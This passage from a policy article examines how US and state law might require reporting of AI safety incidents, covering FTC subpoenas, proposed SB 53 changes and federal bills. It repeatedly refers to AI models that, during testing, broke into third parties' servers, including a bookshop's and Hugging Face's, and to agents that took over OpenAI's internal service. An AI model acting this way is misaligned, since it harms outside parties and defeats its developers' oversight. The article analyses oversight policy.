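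These are the right questions, and a reporting law could require answers to most of them within days. A single senator cannot compel a reply. Members of Congress had also demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local. METR testified in the Senate on 30 September, but its agreement with OpenAI had kept it from examining the company's response to the attack.

Prosecutors and regulators have more power. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI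 over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The commission is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it didn't need a new AI law. That power also limits what it is likely to ask. It can examine whether a company misled its customers about safety, but a third party whose server a model entered during a test was not a customer. An inquiry that begins months after an event also comes too late to serve as an early warning.

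### Proposals to widen the rules

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposes to define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

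OpenAI's wording would cover the bookshop case, and "could" would bring in some near misses. But it requires a threat to confidential information, so a model that only knocked the shop's website offline might not count. It is also limited to third parties, so it would have left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own internal service, days before the attack on Hugging Face, though the company separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls.

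In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Such an order can improve how agencies use their powers, but it can't change a definition in a statute.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, under dates announced on 3 December, the six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after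 the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor working inside a company might well notice an unreported incident, but its contract would determine whether it could tell anyone, and METR's experience suggests that the terms could vary a good deal.

Three major proposals before Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the most relevant to evaluation incidents, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would no longer depend on a developer's invitation. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the bookshop owner would have a claim, but would first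 have to find out about the attack. None of the three was law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

### Cost, security and candour

Industry's most practical objection is that every state will have its own rules. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed California's auditing bills for this reason. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline adds another state standard while the Trump administration is trying to replace such state laws with a federal standard.

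The burden of reporting looks small, at least for incident reports. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Both states can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. Monitoring is the larger burden. In its larger search, Anthropic reviewed millions of transcripts more closely and found no serious incident that it didn't already know about. A definition that counted every odd action by a model would overwhelm a state office with reports, so the Office of Emergency Services is right to want a threshold. But $1 billion is far higher than the threshold needs to be for that purpose. Unauthorised access to an outsider's system would be a much more useful threshold, and it would have produced only a handful of reports that summer.

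The need to hide security flaws is a reason to keep some reports confidential for a time, as the state laws already do, but it doesn't justify withholding the fact that an incident happened from the victims, who most need to know.

The more serious worry is that subpoenas could make companies less candid. Anthropic had no legal duty to search its records in July, but it did so and published what it found. The FTC's first two confirmed subpoenas went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published the longest accounts of their incidents. A company that expects each discovery to bring a subpoena may search less carefully, or let its lawyers write the account.

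Voluntary disclosure was uneven, however. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't rule out incidents involving their models. Within two months Meta and Google had both confirmed break-ins, each after a journalist had found out. A law can reduce the conflict of interest in self-reporting by punishing failure to report rather than the incident itself, as New York's penalties mostly do.

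Some advocates want to go further and create a permanent investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. The board can issue subpoenas but can't fine anyone or write regulations. Airlines and manufacturers help it establish the facts but take no part in its analysis, and courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This arrangement gives companies a reason to be frank and lets the board decide which questions to ask.

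Such a body would fix the main weakness of the investigation at OpenAI, where the company chose the questions and the dates. It could also examine a government tester, just as the safety board, which is independent of the aviation regulator, has often criticised that regulator. Staffing would be difficult, because most qualified people work for developers or for testers that depend on them. The board also relies on a rule that aircraft operators must notify it of accidents immediately. An AI investigator that relied on SB 53, as California's officials read it, would not have received a report of the attack on Hugging Face.
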